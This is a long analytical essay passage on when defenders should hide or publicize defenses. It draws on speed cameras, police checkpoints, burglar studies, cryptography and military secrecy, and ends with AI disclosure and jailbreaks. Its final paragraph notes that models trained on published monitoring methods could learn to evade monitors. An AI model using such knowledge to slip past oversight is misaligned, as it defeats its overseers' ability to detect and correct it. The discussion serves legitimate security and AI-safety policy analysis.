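The two countries differ in other ways, so secrecy may not explain the whole contrast. In Mexico, for instance, thieves take more than half of stolen vehicles at gunpoint. But the results fit the theory that hiding a device spreads its benefit beyond the buyer, while publicizing it gives the buyer more of the benefit and sends some thieves elsewhere.

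### Speed cameras

A driver who sees a speed camera can slow down for a few hundred meters and then speed up again. *The effects of speed cameras* (Corbett and Simon, 1999) calls such drivers "manipulators". If manipulators are common, visible cameras will reduce speeding mainly nearby.

New Zealand has tried both approaches. Its transport agency now puts warning signs at all fixed cameras, and AutoTrader's *NZTA now controls the speed camera network* reports that compliance with the speed limit at ten new sites rose from 57 to 98 percent. The effect is large, but these figures don't show how people drive a kilometer past the cameras.

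In mid-1997, police in one of the country's four regions began hiding their mobile cameras on roads with a 100 km/h limit. The other regions kept theirs highly visible. Police could use cameras only on certain signed stretches of road, so drivers knew roughly where cameras might be. Compared with the rest of the country, the region with hidden cameras saw speeds, crashes and casualties fall on those stretches and on 100 km/h roads generally. Crashes were still down when evaluators analyzed two years of data, although public attitudes had largely returned to their earlier state by then.

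The trial was publicized, so its results can't separate the effect of hiding the cameras from the effect of telling drivers they were hidden. Hidden cameras also catch drivers who would have braked for visible ones, and the extra fines may explain part of the results. Because the trial covered only one region, some other local change could also have contributed.

Global Road Safety Partnership's *Use of marked vs unmarked road policing vehicles* (2026) finds a similar pattern in other research. Visible enforcement reduces local speeding at least as well as covert enforcement, while covert enforcement has a broader effect on speeding and crashes across an area. It therefore recommends using both. It also cites a study in which covert enforcement worked best when police stopped speeders immediately, which suggests that drivers need to learn promptly that they were being watched.

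The amount of enforcement may matter more than its visibility. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Speed Limit Enforcement* describes a meta-analysis of covert mobile cameras in Victoria, Australia, and visible ones in Queensland and Ireland. In all three places, greater camera use was associated with fewer crashes.

### Unpredictable checkpoints in India

The strongest evidence on unpredictability comes from a randomized trial reported in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2024). Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues worked with police in Rajasthan on a drunk-driving crackdown that involved 223 police stations in 2010 and 2011. Police chiefs ranked the three best places in their areas to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then always held checkpoints at the top-ranked place, others rotated among all three on random days, and a control group held none. Drivers had little reason to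 expect any checks, since surveyors saw only seven checkpoints on 925 nights in the control areas.

Across all stations with checkpoints, accidents at night fell by 17 percent and deaths by 25 percent during the crackdown and the following 90 days. (The paper's abstract attributes these figures to rotating checkpoints alone, but its detailed results attribute them to both kinds together.) Stations with rotating checkpoints had 35 percent fewer accidents and 36 percent fewer deaths at night, although the fall in deaths narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The effect was almost as strong after the checkpoints ended as during them. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on accidents or deaths at night.

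Drivers learned where the fixed checkpoints were. The more often police ran them, the fewer drunk drivers they caught per night, while the number caught at rotating checkpoints stayed steady.

However, drivers didn't simply move to the next-best road. After the crackdown, police held one last checkpoint on the second-ranked road in each area. In areas with fixed checkpoints, where police had not checked that road before, they caught 32 percent fewer drunk drivers there than in the control areas. In areas with rotating checkpoints, they caught 63 percent fewer. Drivers who met police on one road apparently expected them on others too, though this caution lasted only about 39 days in the areas with fixed checkpoints. These estimates are rough because only 109 stations held the final check.

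The trial can't fully separate the effect of making checkpoints unpredictable from the effect of covering more roads. Police who rotated their checkpoints covered three roads, so they might have done as well with a published timetable for all three. Police also skipped many scheduled checkpoints, and the accident records don't show whether anyone had been drinking.

Banerjee and colleagues considered announcing the crackdown in some areas, but they couldn't be sure that all drivers would hear about it in time. They instead estimated the effect of an announcement with a model of how drivers learn. Given what drivers believed at the start, the best campaign would have lasted 100 days, long enough to convince them that police were checking every road. If drivers had correctly understood the police's plans from the start, the best campaign would have lasted 20 days, with 90 percent of checkpoints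 on the favorite road. By this estimate, police could run a much shorter crackdown if they gave drivers credible information about it.

### Announced crackdowns in Belgium

Belgian police announce some of their crackdowns. As the earlier speeding examples showed, concentrated enforcement that drivers know about can deter more speeding than the same resources spread evenly. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) work out when this holds.

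Suppose 50 percent of drivers speed when there is no risk of a fine, 45 percent when the risk is 10 percent, and 20 percent when the risk is 20 percent. The police have enough resources for an average risk of 10 percent. If they spread enforcement evenly, 45 percent of drivers speed. If they announce a 20 percent risk on half the roads and do not enforce the limit on the rest, 20 percent speed on the first half and 50 percent on the second, an average of 35 percent.

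Crackdowns work here because raising the risk from zero to 10 percent deters few drivers, while raising it from 10 to 20 percent deters many. If only 30 percent of drivers sped at a risk of 10 percent, spreading enforcement evenly would work better. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police generally need at most two levels of enforcement. The lower level can be above zero, whereas in Lazear's model it is zero.

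Offenders must also be unable to move easily to the group with less enforcement. In one illustration, the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes and nobody with blue eyes. The plan would fail if people could change their eye color.

In the province of Eastern Flanders, police announced which section of highway they would monitor during a given six-hour period. They hid the radar and didn't say which direction of traffic it would cover. Drivers on an announced section had a 20 to 24 percent chance of passing the radar while it was operating, compared with 1 or 2 percent at other times.

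Eeckhout and colleagues used records of more than five million vehicles from 2000 to 2003 to estimate the effect of announcements on speeding. They estimate that announcements reduced speeding by 5 to 16 percent on one major highway and by 8 to 19 percent on another, depending on the statistical model. On a short third highway, speeding fell by 2 to 9 percent, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for traffic and season. These effects are modest for such a large increase in risk. Many drivers may not have heard the announcements.

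Some drivers who heard the announcements may have changed their route or timing, which would make the announcements look more effective than they were. Eeckhout and colleagues think few did, because the alternative routes were slow country roads and obeying the limit added only about three minutes to a 40-kilometer section. The police scheduled the announcements at least a month ahead and rotated them fairly mechanically, so the police are unlikely to have picked times when drivers were about to slow down anyway.

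A more basic limitation is that the study compares announced crackdowns with unannounced periods, rather than with a secret program that uses the radar for as many hours. The data fit the theory in one respect, since police responded to a larger budget for tickets mainly by announcing more crackdowns, without making each one more intense. But their behavior doesn't establish that announcing crackdowns was the best policy.

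### Camera signs without cameras

In August 1995, the authorities put up two speed-camera signs and three smaller repeater signs on a road in Eastleigh, in southern England. There were no speed cameras there or anywhere else in the county. Corbett and Simon surveyed drivers two months before the signs went up, and again two and six months afterwards.

| Drivers' usual speed, by their own account | Before the signs | After two months | After six months |
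|---|---|---|---|
| Within the 30 mph limit | Two-fifths | Two-thirds | Three-fifths |
| 38 mph or more | One in seven | One in 16 | 6% |

Few drivers seem to have learned that there were no cameras. At six months, 40 percent said they had slowed down further since the previous survey, and 2 percent said they had sped up. Half of those who had slowed said they had seen more camera signs near the road, although nobody had added any there. About a fifth of drivers in each of the later surveys said they had also slowed down on roads without signs.

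A few drivers were more skeptical. Two months after the signs went up, 5 percent said they drove well above the limit because they hadn't seen a camera box. One wrote, "it's not the signs that slow you down it's the cameras themselves".

The study's main weakness is that drivers reported their own speeds, and some understated them. It also had no comparison road. The questionnaires may have led some drivers to think cameras were operating, and only 650 of the 1,159 drivers in the second survey answered the third. Corbett and Simon cite earlier research in Devon and Cornwall, in which Winnett measured speeds and found that signs alone made no appreciable difference. Measured speeds are better evidence than drivers' reports, so the success in Eastleigh remains uncertain.

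If the signs did work, real enforcement nearby probably helped. A working red-light camera was about a mile away, and the neighboring city of Southampton had dozens of traffic-enforcement signs. Corbett and Simon think the signs might have been less effective without any cameras nearby.

Another experiment tested a bluff about how strict existing speed cameras were. In the West Midlands, a senior police officer gave a radio interview meant to imply that cameras now reacted to lower speeds, although the setting had not changed. The message was unclear, and national publicity about speeding began to compete with it the next day. Only 14 percent of drivers in the follow-up survey recalled any new local campaign, so the experiment reveals little about whether drivers would have believed the bluff.

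The Welsh property-marking stickers discussed in the previous section are a closer guide to dummy alarms, since the marks themselves seem to have done little. But those stickers came with police visits and television coverage, which a householder who buys a sticker for a nonexistent alarm doesn't get.

To test alarm stickers or dummy cameras soundly, researchers would have to assign them at random and count crimes instead of asking people what they did. The test would also have to be large. If 5 percent of homes are burgled each year, researchers would need about 4,200 homes with stickers and 4,200 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-quarter drop in burglaries.

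If neighboring homes were in different groups, the stickers could move burglaries from one group to the other without preventing any. Moving one burglary per 100 homes would change a rate of 5 percent in both groups to 4 percent with stickers and 6 percent without, so the stickers would seem to cut burglary by a third. The researcher would therefore need to assign stickers to whole neighborhoods, which would reduce this problem but require still more homes. The researcher would also have to follow the homes long enough to see whether burglars learned that the stickers were false.

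## What offenders say they know about defenses

A dummy alarm deters a burglar only if he notices it and thinks it may be real. Game theorists have to assume what an attacker sees and believes, but criminologists have asked burglars in prison, on the street and outside houses they had broken into.

### Finding burglars to ask

For *Snowball's Chance in Hell*, Wright, Decker and colleagues (1992) recruited 105 active burglars in St. Louis. A former offender with ties to the underworld helped them find burglars, who then recommended others. The researchers avoided referrals from police and probation officers. They took 70 of the burglars to the scene of a recent burglary and asked them to reconstruct it.

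Police had never arrested 44 of the 105 for burglary, and another 35 had been arrested but never convicted. A survey of convicted burglars could have reached only a quarter of this group. The 44 also said they offended more often than those who had been arrested, so prison samples may leave out some of the most active burglars, and perhaps those best at judging defenses.

For *Residential Burglary*, Cromwell, Olson and Avary recruited 30 active burglars in a Texas city in the late 1980s in much the same way, though local criminal justice agencies referred the first three. They interviewed each burglar and then drove around with them in up to eight further sessions. The burglars used a scale of 0 to 10 to rate houses as targets, both those that they or others had burgled and those that participants considered too risky.

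In the largest of these studies, *Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective*, Blevins, Kuhns and Lee (2012) invited 1,513 imprisoned burglars in North Carolina, Kentucky and Ohio to complete a questionnaire, and 422 did. A foundation set up by the alarm industry paid for the work, according to UNC Charlotte's *Through the eyes of a burglar*.

### Alarms, signs, cameras and dogs

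Blevins and colleagues gave the prisoners a list and asked them to check everything that would make them avoid a place.

| What the burglar notices | Share who would avoid the place |
|---|---|
| Police officer nearby | 64% |
| Alarm | 53% |
| Outdoor camera | 50% |
| Security sign | 25% |
| Outdoor lighting | 16% |
| Neighborhood watch sign | 13% |

Fewer than half as many checked the security sign as checked the alarm. Dogs were also among the main deterrents, but fewer than a third of the prisoners said they considered a sign warning of a dog.

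The Texas burglars took signs more seriously. More than 90 percent told Cromwell and colleagues that they wouldn't choose a house with an alarm, and about 75 percent said that a sign or window sticker advertising one put them off.

The way the researchers asked probably explains some of the difference. People who fill in a checklist often leave boxes blank. When Blevins and colleagues asked the same prisoners directly whether alarms mattered, 255 of the 351 who answered (73 percent) said yes, compared with 53 percent on the checklist. Signs may also have become more common and less impressive in the two decades between the studies.

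The "yes" answer to the direct question was worded "I prefer not to burglarize a place with an alarm". A burglar with that preference may burglarize the house next door instead, which is Shavell's diversion effect. When asked what they would do if they discovered an alarm after choosing a building, half of the burglars said they would never go ahead, 37 percent said they sometimes would and 13 percent said they always would.

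An alarm can even attract a burglar. Two of the Texas burglars knew how to disarm alarms and took an alarm as a sign that the owner had something worth protecting. A few of the St. Louis burglars drew the same conclusion.

### Whether burglars test a defense

Blevins and colleagues report that about 83 percent of the prisoners would try to find out whether a building had an alarm. However, the prisoners were asked how often they could tell that there was an alarm, so the figure may not measure how many try to find out. They were not asked whether they checked that an alarm, sign or camera was genuine.

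Burglars do test whether anybody is home. Cromwell and colleagues describe burglars who ring the doorbell and ask for someone who doesn't live there, or who find the owner's name on the mailbox, look up the number and listen from outside for the phone to ring. One woman carried her two-year-old to the door and asked for a glass of water. These tests carry little risk, since a burglar who gets an answer can apologize and leave, but testing an alarm usually means setting it off.

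Most of the Texas burglars didn't need to know whether an alarm sign was true. One of them, Richard, said of people who put up such signs, "Maybe they're bluffing, maybe they ain't." He saw no reason to take the chance when so many other houses had no alarm.

Cromwell and colleagues think a burglar generally starts by assuming that someone will see him, that someone is home and that the house is too hard to enter, then looks for evidence against each assumption and breaks in only if he can reject all three. Under this rule, even a doubtful sign of danger counts against the house.

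An alarm sign that few burglars believe can still protect a house, as long as the neighbors don't have one. Suppose a burglar expects to gain $100 from either of two similar houses and would lose $1,000 if he set off an alarm. If he thinks a sign on one house has a 2 percent chance of being true, that house is worth about $22 less to him, so he picks the other. If every house had the sign, he would still expect to gain $78 and would break into one of them, so the signs would prevent almost no burglary.

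Burglars who do go ahead may know a lot about how an alarm works and treat it as a limit on how long they can stay. One of the Texas women said the police took 15 to 20 minutes to respond and that she never spent more than 10 minutes on a house. Another burglar waited for the alarm company to telephone, usually after about five minutes, and reckoned he then had at least five more.

Hiding an alarm may not surprise many experienced burglars, though it may make them leave sooner and take less. *Learning on the job*, by Nee, van Gelder and colleagues, had 56 imprisoned burglars, 50 other offenders and 55 people with no criminal record carry out a mock burglary in a virtual neighborhood. Nee has said that burglars seem to know by second nature how long they can stay before a hidden alarm would bring the police.

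Offenders' knowledge of how police respond to alarms is patchier. Some American police forces won't respond to an alarm until someone verifies it, which a burglar could exploit. About half of the prisoners Blevins and colleagues surveyed knew about such policies, and only about half of those took them into account.

### Signs in a virtual street

Interviewers can't observe whether a burglar would have noticed a sign. Van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the deterrent effect of symbolic guardianship through neighbourhood watch signs*, tested this with 181 burglars in four Dutch prisons and 172 male students. Participants used a virtual-reality headset to scout a middle-class neighborhood for a burglary, and on a second visit they picked the house they would burgle.

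The researchers randomly assigned participants to a neighborhood with neighborhood watch signs, police signs, both or neither. The police sign was addressed to burglars and read, "We are watching you". The signs stood in four places, including the point where every participant entered.

Even so, 28 percent of participants who could have seen the neighborhood watch signs didn't report seeing them, and 40 percent missed the police signs. Some also remembered signs that weren't there. Participants in the version with no signs reported an average of 0.6 sightings of a neighborhood watch sign, as the drivers in Eastleigh reported new camera signs that nobody had put up.

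The signs had little effect. With neighborhood watch signs, participants thought residents were slightly more likely to intervene (2.8 out of 5 instead of 2.5). But they didn't think burglars were more likely to get caught there, and they were no less willing to burgle the neighborhood. They spent about a tenth less time scouting the neighborhood when it had police signs, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for who had noticed the signs.

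Burglars chose houses nearer an exit when there were neighborhood watch signs, about 58 meters from it on average instead of 71, but the students didn't. The signs may have made burglars more cautious without deterring them, but this result was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers accounted for who had noticed the signs.

Such signs may be hard to test on Dutch streets, because residents can put them up whether or not anyone is watching, and thousands of neighborhoods have them. As in the models of pooling, a burglar learns very little from a sign that everyone displays. In an earlier study, burglary fell by 40 percent in one Dutch city soon after the signs first appeared, but publicity about the study may have contributed to the drop.

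The same participants responded more strongly to people. In a second virtual neighborhood, Van Sintemaartensdijk, van Gelder and colleagues (2021), in *Mere presence of informal guardians deters burglars*, varied whether a resident was absent, present, watching or ready to intervene. The resident's presence alone was enough to deter burglars. This fits with what burglars have told interviewers for decades. Of the 30 burglars interviewed in Texas, 28 said they would never knowingly enter an occupied house.

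As in the laboratory games, nobody risked prison, so signs may matter more on a real street. The experiments also couldn't show diversion to another area, because participants had to choose a house in the neighborhood they were given.

### What burglars hear from others

Some burglars know about a defense before they reach the house. Among the prisoners Blevins and colleagues surveyed, a little under one in five had received information from an insider before a burglary, about as many had received it from a friend, and just under a third had watched the place themselves.

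In the Texas interviews, burglars said they learned from maids, gardeners and repair workers when a family would be away, what it owned and where its security was weak. Many of these workers were just talking about their jobs and didn't know they were helping a burglar. A pawn shop employee gave one burglar copies of jewelry appraisals with the owners' addresses. A roofer learned the daily routine of almost everyone on a block, then came back two weeks after the roofing job and burgled nearly every house.

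A householder who hides a safe or an alarm therefore has to hide it from everyone who works in the house, including the installer. One of the Texas burglars took a job installing alarms to learn how to disarm them.

Offenders also learn methods from each other. Cromwell and colleagues noticed that burglars in different studies used much the same tricks to check whether anyone was home. They suggest that burglars may learn them on street corners and in bars and prisons, although common sense could also explain the similarity. Novices often go along as lookouts for older burglars, who teach them the techniques.

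All this hearsay is about either a particular house or a general technique. It doesn't show that burglars follow news of crime prevention schemes the way Laycock suggested they did in Wales. Blevins and colleagues didn't ask whether the prisoners had heard of any police campaign.

### How far to believe the answers

Burglars interviewed in an office seem to exaggerate both how carefully they plan and how little frightens them. In their first interview, many of the Texas burglars described methodical burglaries. But when Cromwell and colleagues visited the sites with them, more than 75 percent of the burglaries turned out to be opportunistic. For instance, a burglar had passed a house with an open garage, or had been there before as a guest or delivery driver. The researchers call this way of remembering a crime as it should have gone "retrospective rationalism".

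The share of opportunists depends partly on the definition. Cromwell and colleagues included burglars who drove around looking for a chance. Bennett and Wright, who interviewed burglars in English prisons, counted only those who acted on the spot, which came to 7 percent. The American prisoners fell between the two. Of these, 12 percent said they usually planned, 41 percent said they usually acted on the spur of the moment and 37 percent said it varied.

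The Texas burglars also exaggerated their ability to deal with dogs and alarms. About 30 percent said at first that dogs didn't bother them, yet the sight or sound of a dog almost always led them to reject a house during the drives. Several boasted of disarming alarms, but when the researchers pressed them for details, almost all admitted that they didn't know how. The burglars lost nothing by rejecting a house on a trip the researchers paid for, so the drives may exaggerate their caution. Still, both corrections to the burglars' accounts suggest an attacker who gathers less information than he claims and is easier to deter.

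Honest burglars can also be wrong about their past. In the University of Portsmouth's *The virtual burglary project*, Nee describes interviewees' memories as "very prone to error", which is one reason she and her colleagues prefer to watch offenders in simulations. Drugs and alcohol probably make these memories less reliable. In the American survey, 73 percent of the prisoners said they had been using one or the other during at least one burglary.

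The most serious problem is that interviewers rarely meet people whom a defense has deterred from crime altogether. Suppose 100 people in a town consider burglary, and alarm signs deter 80 of them from ever trying it. Of the 20 who become burglars, 5 avoid houses with signs. A researcher who interviews those 20 will report that signs deter 25 percent of burglars, although the signs influenced 85 of the 100 people who considered burglary. Interviews are a better guide to how active burglars choose between houses than to how many people a defense stops from becoming burglars.

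Cromwell and colleagues cite an experiment in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, that supports what burglars say about alarms. The police matched businesses and schools in pairs and put an alarm in one of each pair. Attempted burglaries fell by 55 percent at the sites with alarms and by 8 percent at the others. These alarms were real and rang at the police station, so the experiment doesn't show whether a sign alone would deter burglars.

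### Perceived risk and actual risk

A burglar who can see an alarm box can still only estimate the chance that the police will catch him. In *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005) tested whether people's estimates of such risks correlate with the real ones. They interviewed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties by telephone about the certainty, severity and speed of punishment, and compared the answers with official statistics for each county.

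They found almost no connection between how likely or severe punishment was where people lived and how likely or severe people thought it was. Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *Gary Kleck*, a summary of the research, reports no significant difference between the perceptions of criminals and non-criminals. People in counties with more police officers per resident don't expect a higher risk of arrest.

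*Objective Risks and Individual Perceptions of Those Risks*, a later essay, criticizes economists for assuming that people's perceptions track actual punishment and for overlooking evidence that they don't. More than 80 percent of the deterrence research in economics journals compares whole populations, and the essay argues that this reveals little about deterrence if people don't know the risks where they live.

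Others consider the mismatch misleading and uninformative, according to *Reassessing the missing link in general deterrence research*, which tries to bridge the two positions. It draws on coherent arbitrariness, the idea from behavioral economics that people's first estimate of something can be almost random while their later estimates move sensibly from it. One man may put his chance of arrest at 10 percent and another at 40 percent for no good reason, yet both may raise their estimates after seeing more patrols. A survey that compares people in different counties at one time could miss that response.

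The survey also covered average punishment across a county, which few people have reason to know. But people can learn about enforcement they experience themselves. Drivers in Rajasthan who had encountered a police checkpoint became more cautious on other roads.

Because the actual risk of capture is only weakly linked to the risk attackers perceive, a real improvement in defenses won't deter them unless they learn of it. Suppose an attacker gains 10 if he gets away and loses 30 if he is caught, so he stays away if he thinks the chance of capture is above 25 percent. The true chance is 30 percent, but half of attackers guess 15 percent and half guess 40 percent. Those who guess 15 percent attack. If the defender raises the true chance to 45 percent and nobody notices, she catches more attackers but deters no more of them. If she instead leaves it at 30 percent and convinces everyone of that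 figure, they all stay away.

Publishing the odds would backfire if most attackers already overestimated the risk, as would publishing the share of honeypots. A defender also can't assume that attackers will hear an announcement. The drivers who missed the Belgian announcements are probably an example.

These findings undermine the models in which the attacker knows the defender's odds, at least as descriptions of burglars. To respond to a bluff as the signaling models predict, a burglar would need to know what share of alarm signs are fake, and a burglar who doesn't know how likely the police are to catch him is unlikely to know that. Even the players in the insider-attack game, who were told how many warnings were false, made little use of the number. It is much safer to assume that a burglar sees only some of what is visible at the house and occasionally has a tip from someone who has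 been inside.

Burglars can get by knowing so little about defenses because they have many houses to choose from. An attacker who wants one particular target has more reason to study its defenses and test whether they are real. Some car thieves already test for hidden trackers by leaving a stolen car parked to see whether the police come. A defender who expects to be singled out should give less weight to Richard's willingness to walk away from a possible bluff.

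## Lessons from cryptography, software and military secrecy

Unlike most burglars, someone who wants to read a particular army's telegrams, or to break into a program that millions of people use, may study the defense for months. The owner's disclosures may then help the attacker more than they deter him.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have long planned for attackers who know how a system works. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy's stealing the system should cause its users no trouble.

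A cipher consists of a method and a key. In a very simple one, the method is to replace the letters of the alphabet with consecutive numbers, and the key is the number that stands for A. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of key (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). The designer should assume that everything else, including the method, is public. The mathematician Claude Shannon later put it as "the enemy knows the system". Designers may still keep the method secret, but the cipher must remain secure if the method leaks.

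*Security by Obscurity*, a post on Princeton University's CITP blog, gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than methods. The owner can use different keys at different times and places, so losing one does limited damage. She can also calculate how hard a randomly chosen key is to guess, whereas nobody can calculate how long an enemy will take to work out a secret method or bribe someone who knows it. The simple cipher has only 26 keys, so an enemy can try them all in minutes. With a modern key of 128 random bits, an attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years on average.

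Suppose an army has cipher machines at 500 telegraph stations and the enemy captures one. If the army relied on keeping the method secret, it has to replace all 500 machines, whereas if it relied on a secret key, it only has to send out a new one. Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace.

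The principle also permits secret random draws. Police can publish the odds of guarding each target but hide today's assignment, with the draw as their key. But the draw has to be truly random. German operators of the Enigma cipher machine in World War II had a rule against swapping a letter with its neighbor in the alphabet, because they thought such swaps were too easy to guess. Once the Allies discovered the rule, they had fewer combinations to test.

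Many defenses have no small, replaceable secret. CITP gives the example of a troopship, which has to cross the ocean by some route. The navy can only hide that route, which may be hard to change once the ship has sailed. Likewise, a car owner can't move a hidden kill switch every day.

Critics describe a defense that depends on hiding how it works as "security by obscurity", but they don't usually claim that hiding is useless. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that hiding the design may make an attack harder if the owner has already taken every known precaution. They object to relying on obscurity as the main protection, because it gives the owner a false sense of security and keeps others from finding her mistakes.

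### When attackers can keep trying

Programmers say there is no security through obscurity, but soldiers hide their minefields. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, explains the difference by comparing a firewall, a program that controls which traffic can enter a computer network, to a pit covered with leaves, which is a kind of one-time ambush.

| | Hidden pit | Firewall |
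|---|---|---|
| How often can an attacker try? | Perhaps once, at the risk of his life | Thousands of times, cheaply and from anywhere |
| What does he learn? | Nothing he can use if he dies in the pit | Whether each probe got through |
| Can he tell other attackers? | Only if he survives or someone sees him fall | Instantly, online |
| Do defenders learn too? | They may gain little by telling outsiders about the pit | Its makers can fix the flaws that attacks reveal |

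The second and third questions matter because the next attacker may benefit from the first one's experience. Swire imagines a program with twelve ways in, eleven of which freeze it permanently. Someone with one copy who picks at random has an eleven in twelve chance of ruining it. Someone with twelve copies is certain to find the safe way in, and on average ruins five or six copies first. If he then posts the answer online, everyone else can get in on the first try.

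*Re: Security & Obscurity* (Aitel 2004), a reply to Swire on a mailing list for security researchers, argues that even this overstates how well the traps work. A researcher who runs a program on his own computer can restore it to its original state after every failure, so he needs only one copy. Swire answers that some programs run on somebody else's system, where an outsider doesn't have continuous access. The distinction matters for AI because a person who downloads a model can test it privately without limit, while a company that runs the model on its own computers can watch for suspicious users and block them.

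Defenders can make repeated attacks more like first attacks by changing the defense. Suppose a pit lies across one of four paths, and an intruder got through safely on the second path yesterday. If the pit stays where it is, he is certain to get through again on that path. If the defender fills in the pit each night and digs another on one of the four paths at random, the intruder has a one in four chance of falling in, the same as on his first attempt.

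In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), Swire argues that whether to disclose depends on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Programmers who publish their code assume disclosure mainly helps defenders, while armies assume it mainly helps attackers. When it would help both a lot, the owner may do best to share the information only with people she trusts. When it would help neither, the information is usually already public.

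Surveillance is an exception to Swire's case for openness in computer security. A soldier who sees a comrade fall into a pit learns where it is, but he can pass a hidden camera many times without noticing it. Swire therefore thinks openness may suit firewalls and mass-market software but not wiretaps or systems that detect intruders.

The defender can still reveal surveillance by acting on what she sees. In World War I, British codebreakers read a German telegram that offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. They wanted to tell the Americans without revealing to Germany that Britain could read German codes, so they made the leak appear to come from inside the Mexican government.

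### Showing a weapon without explaining it

A defense that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but doesn't tell the Americans in time. Revealing that machine would not have made it less effective, but many real military capabilities work less well once a rival learns of them and can take countermeasures.

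In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. American leaders kept this secret because they feared the Soviets would respond, for instance by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually told the Soviets, and the United States took years to recover some of its ability to track the submarines.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability if it could find another way to do the same thing, and if its rival may not be able to respond effectively. Broadly, states should hide capabilities that a rival could easily counter.

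In 1983 the American government released intercepted Soviet radio messages to show that the Soviets were lying about how they had shot down a Korean airliner. This revealed that the Americans could listen to Soviet air defense communications. But the Americans had other ways to gather such intelligence, and changing procedures would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets.

An invented example shows how the two conditions combine. A capability would be worth 10 to a state in a war, and revealing it would bring political benefits worth 3. If the rival has a 60 percent chance of finding a countermeasure, the state can expect to lose 6 by revealing the capability, so it should keep it secret. If a backup could replace three-quarters of what the state would lose, the expected loss falls to 1.5 and the state should reveal the capability. It should also reveal the capability if it has no backup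 but the rival has only a 20 percent chance of finding a countermeasure, because the expected loss is then 2.

A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. Green and Long report that in the 1980s the United States let the Soviets see that its stealth aircraft were effective, while apparently feeding them false information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had a system to counter stealth. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends combining disclosure and secrecy in this way. For example, a navy might show that it can hit ships from a great distance but keep the technical data secret. Holmes also warns that extreme secrecy can weaken a weapon, because crews who never use it in realistic conditions won't use it well in a war.

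The middle course is harder when a demonstration reveals the method. Green and Long mention reports that the United States could disable North Korean missiles before launch. If it did this once as a warning, North Korean engineers could look for the flaw and fix it, but North Korea might not believe a claim made without a demonstration.

### Do the lessons of software apply to AI?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, but held back the largest version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Other researchers objected with arguments from computer security. They said attackers would soon build their own version and defenders needed to study the withheld model.

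Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reply that these arguments depend on particular features of software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Openness is much less attractive when any of these features is missing.

In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The researcher admitted that the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys. Owners around the world would have had to change their locks by hand. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

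Software researchers usually deal with the risk by telling the owner about a flaw before publishing it, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This works only if the owner can fix the flaw during the delay. When a patch takes 30 days, a 60-day wait gives most users time to install it before attackers read about the flaw, but the same wait makes almost no difference when the flaw is in locks that take ten years to replace.

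Shevlane and Dafoe think many misuses of AI are closer to the lock problem. For example, criminals have used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and hard to change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, though its other benefits might outweigh this harm.

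They also point out that publication most helps attackers of intermediate skill, who can apply an idea but wouldn't have thought of it. The least skilled can't use the information, and the most skilled could find it themselves. So even if an owner is right that a hostile government already knows her weaknesses, publishing them may still help some less skilled attackers.

Their main concern is research that others could misuse, rather than a developer's account of its own safeguards. But developers face a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. A company that runs a model itself may be able to stop a particular wording from working quickly, but if that wording exploits a more general weakness in the model, users may find another that works just as well. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't patch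 their copies.

Hall and colleagues defend transparency by citing the history of computer security. Companies used to threaten researchers who reported flaws, and some still do, but many now pay for such reports. The American standards agency NIST chooses new ciphers through public competitions in which entrants must publish their full designs, so that experts everywhere can try to break them. This approach relies on the idea behind a programmers' saying, "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow".

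Their most detailed example is anonymization. Companies and governments used to publish personal data, including the viewing histories of Netflix customers, after removing people's names. Experts had warned that this was unsafe, but most data owners took the danger seriously only after researchers identified people in the published data. Owners then became more careful, and researchers developed better methods whose limits they could state mathematically. The case supports the claim that outsiders find flaws that owners miss. It also supports Shevlane and Dafoe's warning about flaws that nobody can patch, because the owners could not take back the data they had already released.

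Hall and colleagues show that a whole field came to prefer openness. That preference is weaker evidence for openness than a comparison of similar open and closed systems would be. The field's experience also comes mostly from products that their makers could update.

Hall and colleagues concede that AI has one problem for which they know of no good parallel in computer security. Developers often train and control AI systems with numerical measures of good behavior, and people who know a measure can learn to satisfy it without behaving well. Hall and colleagues still think that transparency about such measures has important benefits.

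### Should detection methods stay secret?

The same concern applies to systems that detect misuse. A bank doesn't tell fraudsters which transactions it considers suspicious. Some critics of public safety reports argue that AI developers shouldn't publish how they detect dangerous behavior, what level triggers an alarm, or how staff respond. In their view, detection works only while attackers don't know what the defender is looking for.

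The argument also applies to AI models that might evade controls. Developers train models on text from the internet, which may include published descriptions of how developers test and monitor models. A later model could learn from them what the monitors look for and avoid it.

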